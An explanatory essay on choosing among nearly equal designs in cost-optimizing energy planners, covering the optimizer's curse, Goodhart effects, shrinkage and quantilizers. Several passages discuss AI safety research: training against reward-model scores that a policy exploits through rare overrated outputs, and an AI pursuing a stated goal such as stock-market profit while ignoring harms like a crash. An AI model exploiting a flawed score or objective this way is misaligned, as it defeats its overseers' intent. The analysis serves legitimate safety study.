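# Exact versus randomized choice among nearly equal designs in cost-optimizing planners

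## How a planning model picks one design out of many near-equals

Least-cost planning models are computer models that engineers and governments use to decide what to build. From a demand forecast and a list of technologies with their prices, a model finds the cheapest combination that meets every requirement. Energy planners have relied on these models since the 1970s, according to *ORACLE* (Turan, Moret and Bardow, 2025), a paper on mapping the alternatives to the cheapest design. The costs of very different designs often differ by much less than the error in estimating them, but the software still returns only one design. A planner can accept that design, however small its cost advantage, or treat the whole group as equally good and pick one at random. The better choice depends on the source of the cost advantage and on what would be lost by picking at random.

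### What goes in and what comes out

A planning model's decision variables are the quantities the planner is free to set, such as gigawatts of wind power in Denmark or the flow along a cable from France to Spain between three and four in the morning on 9 February. The cost function puts a price on each one and adds up the total. The constraints are the conditions any acceptable design has to meet. For example, supply has to match demand in every place and every hour, and no cable can carry more than its capacity.

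*Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems* (Pedersen, Victoria and colleagues, 2021) models the European power system for every hour of 2011, with 30 nodes, one per country, and 50 cross-border lines between them. In each country, the model can build onshore and offshore wind, solar panels, gas turbines, batteries and hydrogen storage, all starting from zero capacity. The resulting problem has about 3 million variables and 7 million constraints, and a commercial solver can solve it in under 15 minutes on a four-core machine.

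When the cost and the constraints are all linear in the variables, the problem is a linear program: choose x to minimize c·x, subject to Ax ≤ b and Fx = d. Here x is the list of decision variables, c is the list of unit costs, A and b encode the limits, and F and d encode the balances. Some choices, such as whether a reactor exists, can't be fractional, and a model that forces those variables to take whole values is a mixed-integer program. Mixed-integer programs are harder to solve, and their solvers work through a long series of ordinary linear programs.

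The solver is the software that finds x. The feasible designs, those that meet every constraint, form a solid with flat faces and sharp corners in a space of millions of dimensions. Because cost is linear, one of the corners always has the lowest cost, though other points may tie with it. Two families of methods dominate energy modeling, according to *Harder, better, faster, stronger* (2024), a study of how solvers behave on large energy models. The simplex method moves from corner to neighboring corner, lowering the cost as it goes, until no neighbor is cheaper. The barrier method moves through the inside of the solid and stops when it is close enough to the lowest cost.

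A solver or planner returns a single design, x\*, and its modeled cost, v\*. It is an exact optimizer if it returns the design with the lowest modeled cost, however small the lead. The modeled cost is the cost calculated in the model, and the true cost is what the design would cost to build.

### The designs just above the minimum

Hardly anyone who builds these models believes that x\* is the cheapest design in reality. Turan and colleagues go further: given an uncertain future and all the simplifications, they write, modelers can be confident that it isn't. So modelers have taken an interest in what lies nearby. Pick a cost slack ε, say 0.05 for 5%. The near-optimal set is then every design that meets all the constraints and costs at most (1 + ε) times the minimum:

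X(ε) = { x : Ax ≤ b, Fx = d, c·x ≤ (1 + ε) v\* }

Adding a budget to the original problem limits it to the near-equal designs. To explore them, modelers keep the budget but replace the cost objective with another, such as minimizing solar power or maximizing wind power.

Pedersen and colleagues did this for Europe with a 95% cut in emissions from the 1990 level and a slack of 10%. Inside the set, wind capacity and solar capacity each ranged over more than a terawatt, while average electricity demand in the model is about 360 gigawatts (3,152 terawatt-hours over the year). A cost landscape is flat when, as here, very different designs have almost the same modeled cost. They concluded that with an optimum this flat, structural flaws in the model have a large effect on its output. They also suspected that flatness explains why published studies of similar energy systems disagree so much, but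 they did not test this.

Turan and colleagues give a smaller example from a model of Switzerland in 2050. The cheapest design has no coal plants with carbon capture, but some designs in the near-optimal set include them. Someone who saw only x\* might conclude that coal has no place in a reasonably cheap Swiss system, which the model's own results contradict.

### Two technologies, one cent apart

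Suppose a region needs 100 terawatt-hours of electricity a year and can buy it from technology A at 50.00 per megawatt-hour, from technology B at 50.01, or from any mixture of the two. If s is the share that comes from B, the cost per megawatt-hour is 50.00 + 0.01s. This is lowest at s = 0, so the solver chooses only A, even though using only B would cost just 0.02% more (5.001 billion a year instead of 5.000 billion).

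Now suppose that each price is uncertain by 10%, or about 5 per megawatt-hour, which is 500 times the gap. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with that standard deviation, the difference between the two true prices has a standard deviation of about 7, and the chance that A really is cheaper is only 50.06%. Yet if the price of A rises by two cents, to 50.02, the plan switches abruptly from all A to all B. Energy modelers call this penny switching.

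With a cost slack of only 0.02%, the near-optimal set already contains every mixture from all A to all B.

Larger models switch less abruptly between designs, because good wind sites run out and solar panels produce nothing at night, which forces a mix of technologies. They can still switch abruptly, but only in which technology they choose for the next gigawatt.

However, the ranking depends on the error in the difference between the two prices, and errors can cancel. If A and B are two makes of wind turbine, more expensive steel raises the cost of both, so the model can rank them far better than it can price them. But ranking them reliably when they are one cent apart takes a lot of cancelling. Even with a correlation of 0.99 between the two errors, the difference has a standard deviation of about 70 cents, or seventy times the gap.

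### Ties, near-ties and real differences

Suppose that B also costs exactly 50.00. Every mixture of A and B is then optimal, and the result depends on the algorithm. The simplex method returns a corner, which is all A or all B, while the barrier method will most likely return a mixture. In the experiments in *Harder, better, faster, stronger*, designs straight from the barrier method often had twice as many nonzero entries as the corner designs that a follow-up step produced from them, at practically the same cost. Some of those entries were tiny leftovers of the method and had nothing to do with ties. In a model of Bangalore, the barrier design generated more of the electricity at one central site and sent it out by power line, while the corner design generated more at the other sites. The paper warns that readers may take every nonzero entry as necessary for a cheap system when some are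 only artifacts of the algorithm.

In a near-tie, like the original case of A and B, the designs differ in modeled cost, but by much less than the model's error. Any solver running at full precision returns A, so the choice is arbitrary because of the data, not the algorithm. Solvers also can't reliably resolve very small differences, because they work to tolerances. The same study set the barrier method to stop at a relative error of one in a million, which is 5,000 for a system costing 5 billion a year. Mixed-integer solvers often stop at 0.01% or more, which is at least half the gap between A and B.

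If B instead costs 80, with the same 10% uncertainty, the chance that it is actually cheaper than A is below one in a thousand, so building A is the right answer.

The solution x\* looks the same in all these cases, so a planner has to look at the neighboring designs to tell them apart. When the all-A plan costs 50.00 and the alternative costs 50.01, the choice of all-A is a model artifact, a feature of the result that comes from the model's formulation, data or solver and not from the real system. It isn't an artifact when all-A costs 50 and the alternative costs 80.

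### The same choice behind a safety check

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes pairing an AI system with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and the specification states which of those effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or at least a bound on the probability that it fails. Such a specification separates plans that pass from plans that don't, but it need not rank the ones that pass. This is partly deliberate, because Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, to relieve the pressure to optimize further. But someone will still want the cheapest plan that passes. One of the paper's own examples is an AI system that allocates computing capacity optimally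 within economic, legal and security constraints. Once several plans have passed, an AI planner faces the same kind of choice as the solver did between A and B, and if it optimizes exactly, a tiny difference in modeled value determines which plan it picks.

Work in this line generally asks for the best plan among the safe ones. *SMC-ES* (2026), which concerns the automatic design of control policies with safety proofs, seeks the policy with the highest guaranteed reward among those that are safe in every scenario. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis of a British government research program, calls for specifications of task success as well as safety, and for systems that beat existing operations in fields such as electricity grid balancing. Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, keeps grid balancing as a possible application. Dalrymple and colleagues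 warn that a measure that tracks harm well in normal conditions can stop tracking it once a strong planner optimizes against that measure.

### Three claims that can come apart

The argument for drawing at random, in power systems or anywhere else, rests on three claims:

1. Model artifacts often decide which design an exact optimizer returns.
2. Drawing at random among good designs adds little to the true cost.
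3. Drawing at random reduces the exploitation of model errors, that is, the tendency of a search to end up at designs because the model has mispriced them.

People tend to run these together, but each can be true while the others are false.

The first can hold while the second fails, as when rounding decides among a handful of designs at the lowest cost and the planner responds by drawing uniformly at random from all designs within 10% of it. Near a unique optimum of a linear model, cost rises in proportion to distance in every direction, so the near-optimal set grows with the slack ε without changing shape. With n capacities to choose, its volume grows as εⁿ, and the average design in it uses n/(n + 1) of the slack. For six capacities and a slack of 10%, the average draw costs 8.6% more than the cheapest design, provided that no other limit cuts the set off first. The average is lower when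 cost is nearly flat in some directions, because other limits bound the set there before the budget does. Still, a draw limited to 10% above least cost can easily come close to that limit, which is a great deal of money on a national power system.

Choosing a design at random requires defining what is drawn evenly. Pedersen and colleagues sampled half a million designs from their set of near-equals, spread evenly over the total capacity of each technology. Some totals can arise in many more ways than others, so an even draw over totals isn't an even draw over complete designs. They didn't calculate the difference because it would have taken too much computation. Finding the set can also take many runs of the model. Turan and colleagues compared their method with five established ones on the Swiss model. Theirs located the boundary of the set to within 1 gigawatt after 30 runs, and none of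 the others did so in 200.

Choosing at random between near-equal designs can add little cost even when it is certain which one is cheaper. Suppose design A costs 50.00 and design B costs 50.25, and the errors in the two estimates are so completely shared that the difference is certain. A would be cheaper with any solver and under any plausible revision of the data. A planner who drew B by lot would pay just 0.5% more, which many planners would hardly notice.

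The third claim is the weakest, as a data error shows. Suppose a typing mistake prices technology C at 40 when its true cost is 55, while A costs 50 both in the model and in reality. An exact optimizer builds only C because of the mistake. Randomizing helps little here, because the slack that defines the near-optimal set is measured from the lowest modeled cost, which is now the mistaken 40. A slack of 10% allows modeled costs up to 44, which admits only mixtures with at least 60% C. A uniform random draw from those mixtures averages 80% C and a true cost of 54, so it recovers 1 of the 5 that the mistake cost. The set doesn't include a design without C until the slack reaches 25%.

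To avoid such an error, a random draw has to start from a set of options that the error didn't shape. The quantilizer applies this idea by drawing at random from the best fraction of a trusted set, such as designs that engineers would propose. This may well avoid most of the designs that look cheap only because of the error, but the chosen design may still be expensive because the draw also passes up designs that really are cheap.

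## What selecting the lowest modeled cost does when the model is wrong

The mispriced technology C was one large error in one price. Most errors in a planning model are smaller and more widespread, with every cost a little too high or too low. A design can have a low modeled cost because it really is cheap or because the model underestimates its cost. Usually both are true of the design with the lowest modeled cost, so its true cost tends to be higher than its modeled cost, even if the model underprices no more designs than it overprices.

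J. Richard Harrison and James March described this effect in a 1984 article on surprises after decisions, and Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave it its current name. In one of their examples, a decision-maker compares three options that all have a true value of zero. Each estimate has an independent, normal error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the decision-maker expects 0.85 and gets zero. Each estimate is unbiased, so the disappointment comes entirely from picking the highest one.

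The average disappointment shrinks as the options move apart. When neighboring options differ by one standard deviation of error, it is 0.54 and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. A mistake in their simulation had made the original figures too optimistic, with a disappointment of 0.22 at a gap of one standard deviation.

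This bias does not depend on normally distributed errors. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a maximum is never lower than the maximum of the averages. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) use this in *Optimizer's Information Criterion* to show the same bias in minimization: when a decision is chosen to minimize average cost over a sample of data, its cost in that sample is, on average, no higher than its true expected cost.

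### How much of a modeled saving is real

Measure each design's cost as a percentage saving relative to the average design in the group. Write U for the modeled saving, V for the true saving and e for the model's error:

U = V + e

Suppose that V and e are independent and normal, with means of zero. The best straight-line prediction of V from U has a slope equal to the covariance of V and U divided by the variance of U. Since e is independent of V, that covariance is just var(V), and the variance of U is var(V) + var(e). For normal variables the straight line also gives the exact average, so

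E[V given U] = kU, where k = var(V) / (var(V) + var(e))

The factor k is the share of the variance in modeled savings that reflects real differences between designs. It is close to 1 when the model's errors are small relative to those differences and close to 0 when the errors are much larger.

Suppose a flat cost landscape has 1,000 designs. Their true savings have a standard deviation of 0.5% of cost, and the errors have a standard deviation of 2%.

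1. The variances are 0.25 and 4, so U has a variance of 4.25 and a standard deviation of 2.06%. The factor k is 0.25/4.25, or 1/17.
2. The highest of 1,000 independent normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The best-looking design therefore has a modeled saving of 3.24 × 2.06 = 6.7%.
3. Its true saving is on average 6.7/17, or about 0.39%.
4. The top tenth of a normal distribution lies on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. A random pick from the 100 best-looking designs thus has a modeled saving of 3.6% and a true saving of 0.21%.

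Savings are measured against the average of all 1,000 designs, so a random pick from them saves nothing on average. The truly cheapest design saves about 1.6%, but the exact optimizer has about a 1% chance of picking it.

### Overrated, but still the best guess

Nearly all of the winning design's 6.7% modeled saving is luck, and a different design would almost certainly win with a fresh set of errors. Choosing the lowest modeled cost still saves more on average than picking at random from the top tenth, 0.39% against 0.21%. The difference is about 9 million a year on a system costing 5 billion a year. But the exact choice is truly cheaper than the random one in only about 60% of cases.

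Because kU rises with U, the design with the highest modeled saving also has the highest expected true saving, and no rule that uses only the modeled savings can do better on average. The errors don't have to be normal, but they need to be independent of the true savings, share one distribution, and have a density whose logarithm never curves upward, which rules out heavy tails.

People often mistake the optimizer's curse for evidence that the optimizer chose badly. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a study of experiments that compare versions of a product or message, uses an identity to separate overestimating the winner from choosing badly. The regret, which is the loss from not having picked the best option, equals the amount by which the winner's estimate exceeds its own true value minus the amount by which it exceeds the best option's true value. In the flat example,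 the regret is 6.3 − 5.1 = 1.2 points.

Regret depends only on which option the decision-maker picks, so correcting the estimate afterwards doesn't reduce it. To minimize regret, Berman and colleagues recommend picking the option with the highest uncorrected estimate. If the highest estimates tie exactly, the choice between them doesn't matter.

Drawing at random from the top tenth shrinks the overstatement from 6.3 points to 3.4, but the chosen system costs more. A planner who judged success by the gap between modeled and true cost would therefore count the more expensive choice as an improvement.

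### When some designs have larger errors than others

Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 designs use familiar technology, with errors of 1%, and the other 50 use novel technology, with errors of 5%. True savings still have a standard deviation of 0.5%. The factor k is 0.2 for a familiar design and about 0.01 for a novel one. The design with the lowest modeled cost is almost always novel, because larger errors produce more extreme estimates. On average, its modeled saving is 11.3% and its true saving is 0.11%.

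Here a random draw does better than the exact choice. Familiar designs make up about four fifths of the top tenth, and a random pick from it actually saves 0.34%. But randomizing only helps if most of the designs in the draw are free of the large errors, so novel designs must be a small minority. If half of the 1,000 were novel, they would fill nearly the whole top tenth, and a random pick would save 0.07%, against 0.15% for the exact choice.

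Errors can also depend on the true saving itself. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the formula to correlated normal variables. If c is the covariance between true value and error, the factor becomes

k = (var(V) + c) / (var(V) + var(e) + 2c)

When true costs vary more than the model's errors, a negative c raises k. In a flat landscape the errors vary more, so a negative c lowers k. With the original spreads of 0.5% for true costs and 2% for errors, any correlation below −0.25 makes k negative, which means the design with the lowest modeled cost is on average worse than one picked at random. At a correlation of −0.5, it costs about 0.45% more than the average design, and a random pick from the tenth of designs with the lowest modeled costs costs 0.24% more. This could happen if designs look cheap because they shift costs onto something the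 model leaves out, such as grid reinforcement.

A weaker dependence of error on true value is enough to cap the gain. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider true values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Errors have a standard deviation of 2 for options with true values between −1 and 1, and all other options have no error. Extremely high estimates then come only from options in that range, because better options have no errors to raise their estimates. The paper gives 0 as the limit of the average true value as selection becomes stricter, but the limit is actually 1, because options near the top of the range need smaller errors to reach a given high estimate. The gain is capped in either case, but would grow without limit if every option had the larger errors.

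### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Rare blunders in planning models, like a misplaced decimal point or a cost in the wrong currency, are a source of heavy-tailed errors because they can be many times larger than ordinary estimation error.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a blog post that Kwa and Thomas later developed into their paper, explains why the tails matter. When both the true value and the error are normal, very large values of either are so unlikely that a high total usually comes from a moderate amount of each. When the error is heavy-tailed, a high total most likely comes from one enormous error. In that case, stricter selection at first raises the average true value of the selected options, but lowers it again beyond some point.

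Kwa and colleagues prove two results about options whose estimated value exceeds a threshold, assuming that true value and error are independent. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the true values, the average true value of the selected options falls back to the average of all options as the threshold rises. If the errors have tails thinner than any exponential and true values have no upper limit, the selected options' average true value grows without bound. They note that this kind of selection could describe an agent that picks at random among acceptable actions. So randomness alone doesn't help when the bar for "acceptable" is very high, but lowering the bar does.

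Suppose the errors in the flat example still have a standard deviation of 2% but follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed curve, instead of a normal distribution. The best-looking of the 1,000 designs then has an average modeled saving of about 16% and a true saving of 0.07%. A random pick from the ten best-looking designs truly saves about 0.13%, and one from the top hundred saves 0.22%. With normal errors, the best-looking design had the largest true saving and a random pick from the top hundred had the smallest.

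A commenter on the blog post rightly objected that "catastrophic" is a strong word for this, because the outcome is only as bad as not optimizing at all. It can't be worse if the error is independent of the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They too find that the tails of the error matter. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form by dropping independence. In their example, large errors occur mostly where true values are small, and the average true value of the selected options goes to zero, its minimum. In one version, doubling the threshold cuts the average true value to a quarter.

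Kwa and colleagues tested for heavy-tailed errors in two reward models, which developers use to score text when training language models. On most of the tests the scores looked roughly normal, which suggests thin-tailed errors, though one test on random text was ambiguous. Earlier experiments had nevertheless found that training too hard against such scores lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this is likely because the errors and the true value are not independent. Infrastructure models are built differently, so their errors would have to be tested separately.

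Their main theorem shows that softening doesn't always protect against errors either. It concerns a common training method that raises the score but penalizes KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's behavior has moved from its starting point. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and almost no divergence, while its true value stays about where it began. It can do this by very occasionally producing an output whose score is far too high. A quantilizer is safer in this respect because it limits how much more likely any single option can become.

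### An accurate model with an illusory optimum

A model can also be accurate on average and still be badly wrong at the point an optimizer picks. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a simple example. A decision-maker sets a quantity t between 0 and 1, such as the dose of a drug. The true outcome rises linearly from zero to a peak at t₀, then falls linearly back to zero at t = 1. The decision-maker has unlimited noise-free data, spread evenly over the whole range, and fits a straight line through the origin.

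Suppose the peak is at t₀ = 0.99 and the best outcome is 100. The fitted line has a slope of (1 + t₀)/2 × 100 = 99.5. Its root-mean-square error over the data is less than 6, so it passes any ordinary accuracy test, and it stays the same however the data are split or resampled. But because the line rises over the whole range, the modeled optimum is t = 1, where the modeled outcome is 99.5 and the true outcome is zero. The fit is bad only in the last hundredth of the range, which hardly affects the average error but contains the point the optimizer selects.

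A random draw works very well in this case. If the decision-maker picks t uniformly at random between 0.9 and 1, the tenth of the range with the highest modeled outcomes, the average true outcome is about 91. Bastani and colleagues admit that such a sudden drop is unlikely in practice and that they needed it only because the example has a single variable. With many variables, there are many more corners where a model can be wrong without much effect on its average accuracy.

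One simulation modeled refugee resettlement in the United States, where researchers had proposed using predicted employment to match refugees to cities. Each simulated refugee's chance of getting a job depended on the refugee's characteristics and on the city, but not on any interaction between the two, so with every city at capacity, all assignments had the same expected employment rate. Three kinds of prediction model, trained on 33,000 refugees, were used to optimize the placement of 1,000 more across 43 cities. By the models' own predictions, the optimized assignments raised employment by around 60%, but the true gain was zero. Published studies of the real problem had reported gains of 22% to 75%.

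This is strong evidence of overstatement, but it is little help in judging whether exact optimization picks badly, because all assignments in the simulation were equally good. It also does not show that the published gains were false, which the paper acknowledges. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), a team that includes three of the original researchers, re-estimated the gains in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* with methods that rely on observed outcomes and got results consistent with their earlier ones.

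Researchers often evaluate a plan with the model that produced it. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers published in the journal *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that estimated a model, optimized a decision with it and reported a gain. Of these, 53 calculated the gain with a model of the same kind, and 35 used exactly the same model.

### Shrinking the estimates before choosing

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the curse doesn't involve randomness. The planner replaces each modeled saving with the expected true saving given everything known about the errors, then takes the highest. With normal errors this means pulling each estimate toward a prior mean m, the saving that the planner would have expected before running the model:

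adjusted saving = m + k(U − m)

If every design has the same m and the same k, the adjustment corrects the forecast without changing the ranking. In the flat example, the winning design's 6.7% becomes 0.39%, and it still wins.

The ranking can change when k or m differs between designs. If a familiar design has a modeled saving of 2% and a novel one has 5%, with errors of 1% and 5% as before, their adjusted savings are 0.4% and 0.05%, so the familiar design ranks higher. The novel design would need a modeled saving of about 40% to match it.

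With heavy-tailed errors, the adjustment can change the ranking even if all the designs have the same error distribution. A modeled saving of 16% is then much more likely to be a large model error than a real saving, and the highest expected true savings belong to designs with modeled savings of a little over 2%. The table compares the rules for 1,000 designs whose true savings have a standard deviation of 0.5%, assuming the planner knows the error distribution.

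| Standard deviation and type of error | Modeled saving of the best-looking design | True saving: exact choice | True saving: random pick from top tenth | True saving: highest adjusted saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for all designs, normal | 6.7% | 0.39% | 0.21% | 0.39% |
| 1% for 950 designs, 5% for 50, normal | 11.3% | 0.11% | 0.34% | 0.72% |
| 2% for all designs, heavy-tailed | 16% | 0.07% | 0.22% | 0.25% |

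The adjusted choice is at least as good as the random one in every row because a random draw's expected saving is an average over the designs it might pick, which can't exceed the expected saving of the best of them. A planner who doesn't know which designs are novel, only that one in twenty has the larger errors, would pick a design with a modeled saving of about 2.75% and truly save 0.46%, still more than the random draw. Randomizing is therefore justified only if the planner doesn't know the error distribution well enough to adjust for it.

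*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, describes Smith and Winkler's method as hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which means estimating the prior partly from the group of options. When designs are nearly equal, this estimate is sensitive to small mistakes in the assumed error. If modeled savings have a standard deviation of 2.06%, assuming that errors account for 2% gives a true spread of 0.5%. If the errors are really 2.05%, the true spread is only 0.22%, and the winner's expected saving drops from 0.39% to under 0.1%.

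The shape of the prior matters too. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that its shrinkage method had less bias than existing ones in simulations and in experiments at Meta. In the paper's 2025 version, the amount of shrinkage varies between experiments, under a prior that amounts to assuming heavy-tailed true effects, so the most extreme results shrink relatively little. This makes sense if a few product changes work extremely well, but it would do harm in a planning model where the most extreme savings are mostly modeling errors.

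Correcting the estimate can also change which decision method is chosen. Iyengar and colleagues tested a correction formula on a portfolio problem with 40 assets and 100 observations. They varied a setting that controls how cautious the portfolio is, where zero means plain optimization on the sample. Zero necessarily looks best when judged on that same sample, because it is the setting that optimizes for it. The corrected estimate instead favored a setting of 1, which was the true best.

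Shrinkage applied in the wrong place can create an illusory optimum, as another of Bastani and colleagues' examples shows. Refugees go to city A or city B, and in both cities each point of a score x, centered on zero, raises their outcome by b. Almost all past refugees went to B, so the data can't distinguish a general effect of x from an effect specific to B. Ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks a model's coefficients toward zero, splits the effect evenly between the two. The model then predicts that a low score lowers the outcome only half as much in A as in B, so the optimizer sends everyone with a below-average score to A. The predicted gain is about 0.2b per person, but the true gain is zero. The fitted model barely changes from one sample to the next and predicts past outcomes accurately, because so few past refugees went to A. Placing more refugees there would expose the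 mistake.

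## What a quantilizer guarantees and what it gives up

Shrinking the estimates works better than a random draw, but only if the planner knows roughly how large the model's errors are and which designs have them. A quantilizer instead requires a set of designs that the planner would be willing to pick from at random. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, proposed the rule in *Quantilizers*, a paper for a 2016 workshop. She was thinking of AI systems whose stated goal leaves out something their operators care about. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A planner whose cost model misprices something has much the same problem.

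### The rule and its bound

A quantilizer needs a base distribution γ, which gives each design a its probability γ(a). It also needs a fraction q and a ranking of the designs, here by modeled cost. It works in three steps:

1. Rank the designs from the lowest modeled cost to the highest.
2. Go down the ranking until the designs so far have a total base probability of q, counting only part of the last one if it overshoots.
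3. Draw one of these designs at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

At q = 1, a quantilizer samples directly from its base distribution. As q approaches zero, it comes closer to always choosing the lowest-cost design in that distribution.

The designs that survive step 2 have a total base probability of q, so the draw picks each of them with probability Q(a) = γ(a)/q and never picks any other. No design is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base. Let h(a) be the hidden harm of design a, which is the amount by which its true cost exceeds its modeled cost, or zero if it doesn't. The average hidden harm of a draw is then

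Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)h(a) = (1/q) × (average hidden harm under the base)

Expected harm is at most 10 times the base level with q = 0.1 and at most 100 times with q = 0.01. The proof assumes only that h is never negative, so the planner doesn't have to know which designs are harmful or why.

A rule that makes any design more than 1/q times as likely as the base does can't offer this guarantee, because all the hidden harm might be in that design. An exact optimizer puts all its probability on one design, so if engineers would propose that design one time in a million, the optimizer's expected harm could be a million times theirs. Among the rules that stay within the limit, the quantilizer has the lowest average modeled cost, because it gives the cheapest designs as much probability as the limit allows.

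*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, uses the bound to choose q. If the average error under the base is at most c, the expected overestimate after quantilizing is at most c/q, so someone who can accept an expected overestimate of r sets q = c/r. The survey compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has checked any particular apple.

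### A thousand designs, five of them mispriced

Suppose 1,000 designs are equally likely under the base distribution. Five of them contain a model artifact that gives them a modeled cost of 99, though their true cost is 115. Another 200 have correct modeled costs, spread evenly from 100 to 102, and the other 795 cost more than 102. An exact optimizer chooses one of the five, at a true cost of 115.

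With q = 0.1, the quantilizer draws from the 100 designs with the lowest modeled cost. These are the five artifacts and the 95 cheapest sound designs. The sound designs cost 100.475 on average, so the average true cost of a draw is (5 × 115 + 95 × 100.475)/100 = 101.2. With q = 0.01, only ten designs remain and half of them are artifacts, so the average true cost rises to 107.5.

| Fraction q | Designs in the draw | Average modeled cost | Average true cost |
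|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 100.9 | 101.3 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 100.4 | 101.2 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 100.1 | 101.7 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 99.5 | 107.5 |
| 0.005 | 5 | 99.0 | 115.0 |

The average hidden harm under the base is 5 × 16/1,000 = 0.08, and before rounding the two cost columns differ by exactly 0.08/q in every row. The harm reaches its bound here because all the artifacts are among the designs with the lowest modeled cost. The best q is about 0.12, but the planner can't find it from the modeled costs, which keep falling as q shrinks.

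If there are no artifacts, the exact choice costs 100 and the draw with q = 0.1 costs 100.5 on average. The extra 0.5 would be about 25 million a year on a system costing 5 billion. When the five artifacts are present, the draw saves 13.8. The draw is therefore worth its cost on average if the planner thinks the chance of artifacts like these is above about 3.5%.

These figures are averages over many draws, but a country builds its power system only once. With q = 0.1, there is a 95% chance of choosing a design that costs less than 101 and a 5% chance of making the same mistake as the exact optimizer.

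As with the novel designs, the draw helps only if artifacts are rare. If 100 of the 1,000 designs had one, the draw would cost 115, as much as the exact choice. An error in an input that many designs share, such as the mistyped price for technology C, can easily cause this. If one in ten of the engineers' proposals relies mainly on C, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will draw only from those proposals.

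### How much of the base is nearly optimal

The draw with q = 0.1 stays cheap because a fifth of the designs in the base cost at most 2% more than the cheapest sound one. Having many designs of nearly equal cost doesn't guarantee this, because they can still be a tiny share of the designs the planner could draw.

Suppose a design consists of d quantities that the planner can vary freely, and the base is uniform over all designs that cost up to 20% more than the cheapest. When d is large, most of these designs are near the outer edge, so 20% is roughly the typical excess. The share that falls within a cost slack of 1% depends on the shape of the cost function:

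- In a quadratic bowl, the excess cost grows with the square of the distance from the optimum. Designs within an excess e fill a region whose width is proportional to √e and whose volume is proportional to e^(d/2). The share within 1% is (1/20)^(d/2) = 0.05^(d/2).
- In a linear cone, the shape around the unique optimum of a linear program, the volume is proportional to e^d, so the share is 0.05^d.

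| Shape | Free quantities d | Share of the base within 1% of least cost | Average extra cost of a draw with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 2 | 5% | 1.0% |
| Cone | 2 | 0.25% | 4.2% |
| Bowl | 10 | 1 in 3.2 million | 10.5% |
| Cone | 10 | 1 in 10 trillion | 14.4% |

With ten free quantities, a quantilizer with a uniform base and a moderate q tends to pick very expensive designs. Getting within 1% of the minimum cost takes a q so small that the bound is useless. A q that small also requires far too much computation. The blog post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests approximating a quantilizer by sampling about 1/q designs from the base and keeping the best, but at ten seconds per design, 3.2 million samples would take a year on one machine.

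A planner can avoid this by drawing directly from the near-optimal set, as Pedersen and colleagues did for Europe. But a uniform draw from that set is a quantilizer with a uniform base and q equal to the set's share. In the ten-dimensional bowl, its expected harm is at most 3.2 million times the base level. This bound doesn't rule out large harm, though the actual harm could be small, for example if the artifact affects only one corner of the near-optimal set.

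Engineers don't propose designs uniformly at random. If their proposals cost up to 3% more than the cheapest design, with the same shapes and ten free quantities, the share of proposals within 1% of the cheapest is 0.4% in the bowl and one in 59,000 in the cone. If they cost up to 1.5% more, the shares are 13% and 1.7%. Engineers also tend to vary a few quantities and leave the rest at customary values, which lowers d. An expert base can therefore make random choice practical, mostly because the experts' designs are already nearly optimal. The blog post similarly argues that quantilizers built on AI models that imitate people gain little over the imitation itself, and that any gain in power is offset by a loss of safety.

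Expert proposals can also contain the artifact. If half of them are the output of a least-cost model, then the solver's optimum makes up half of the base distribution, and a quantilizer with any q up to 0.5 would select that design every time.

### Averaging designs and planning for the worst

A planner who wants to avoid the single modeled optimum can build the average of several near-optimal designs instead of picking one by lottery. In a linear program the average is always feasible, because if every design meets a linear constraint, so does their average. Its modeled cost equals the average of the designs' modeled costs. If costs are instead convex, meaning that each extra unit costs at least as much as the one before, its modeled cost is at most that average.

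The same holds for true costs if they are also convex, so the average design costs no more than a random draw does on average, without the randomness. With the mistyped price for technology C, the average mixture is certain to cost 54, while the random draw costs 54 only on average. In the 1,000-design example, the average of the 100 cheapest designs would cost at most 101.2, because the artifacts contribute only 5% of that mixture.

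Whole-number choices break this argument. If one design has a reactor and another has none, their average has half a reactor. Fixed costs also cause problems. Suppose a power line can take either of two routes. On each route, the trench costs 40 and a full-capacity cable costs 60, so either line costs 100. The average of the two designs costs 140, because it needs both trenches, each with a half-capacity cable.

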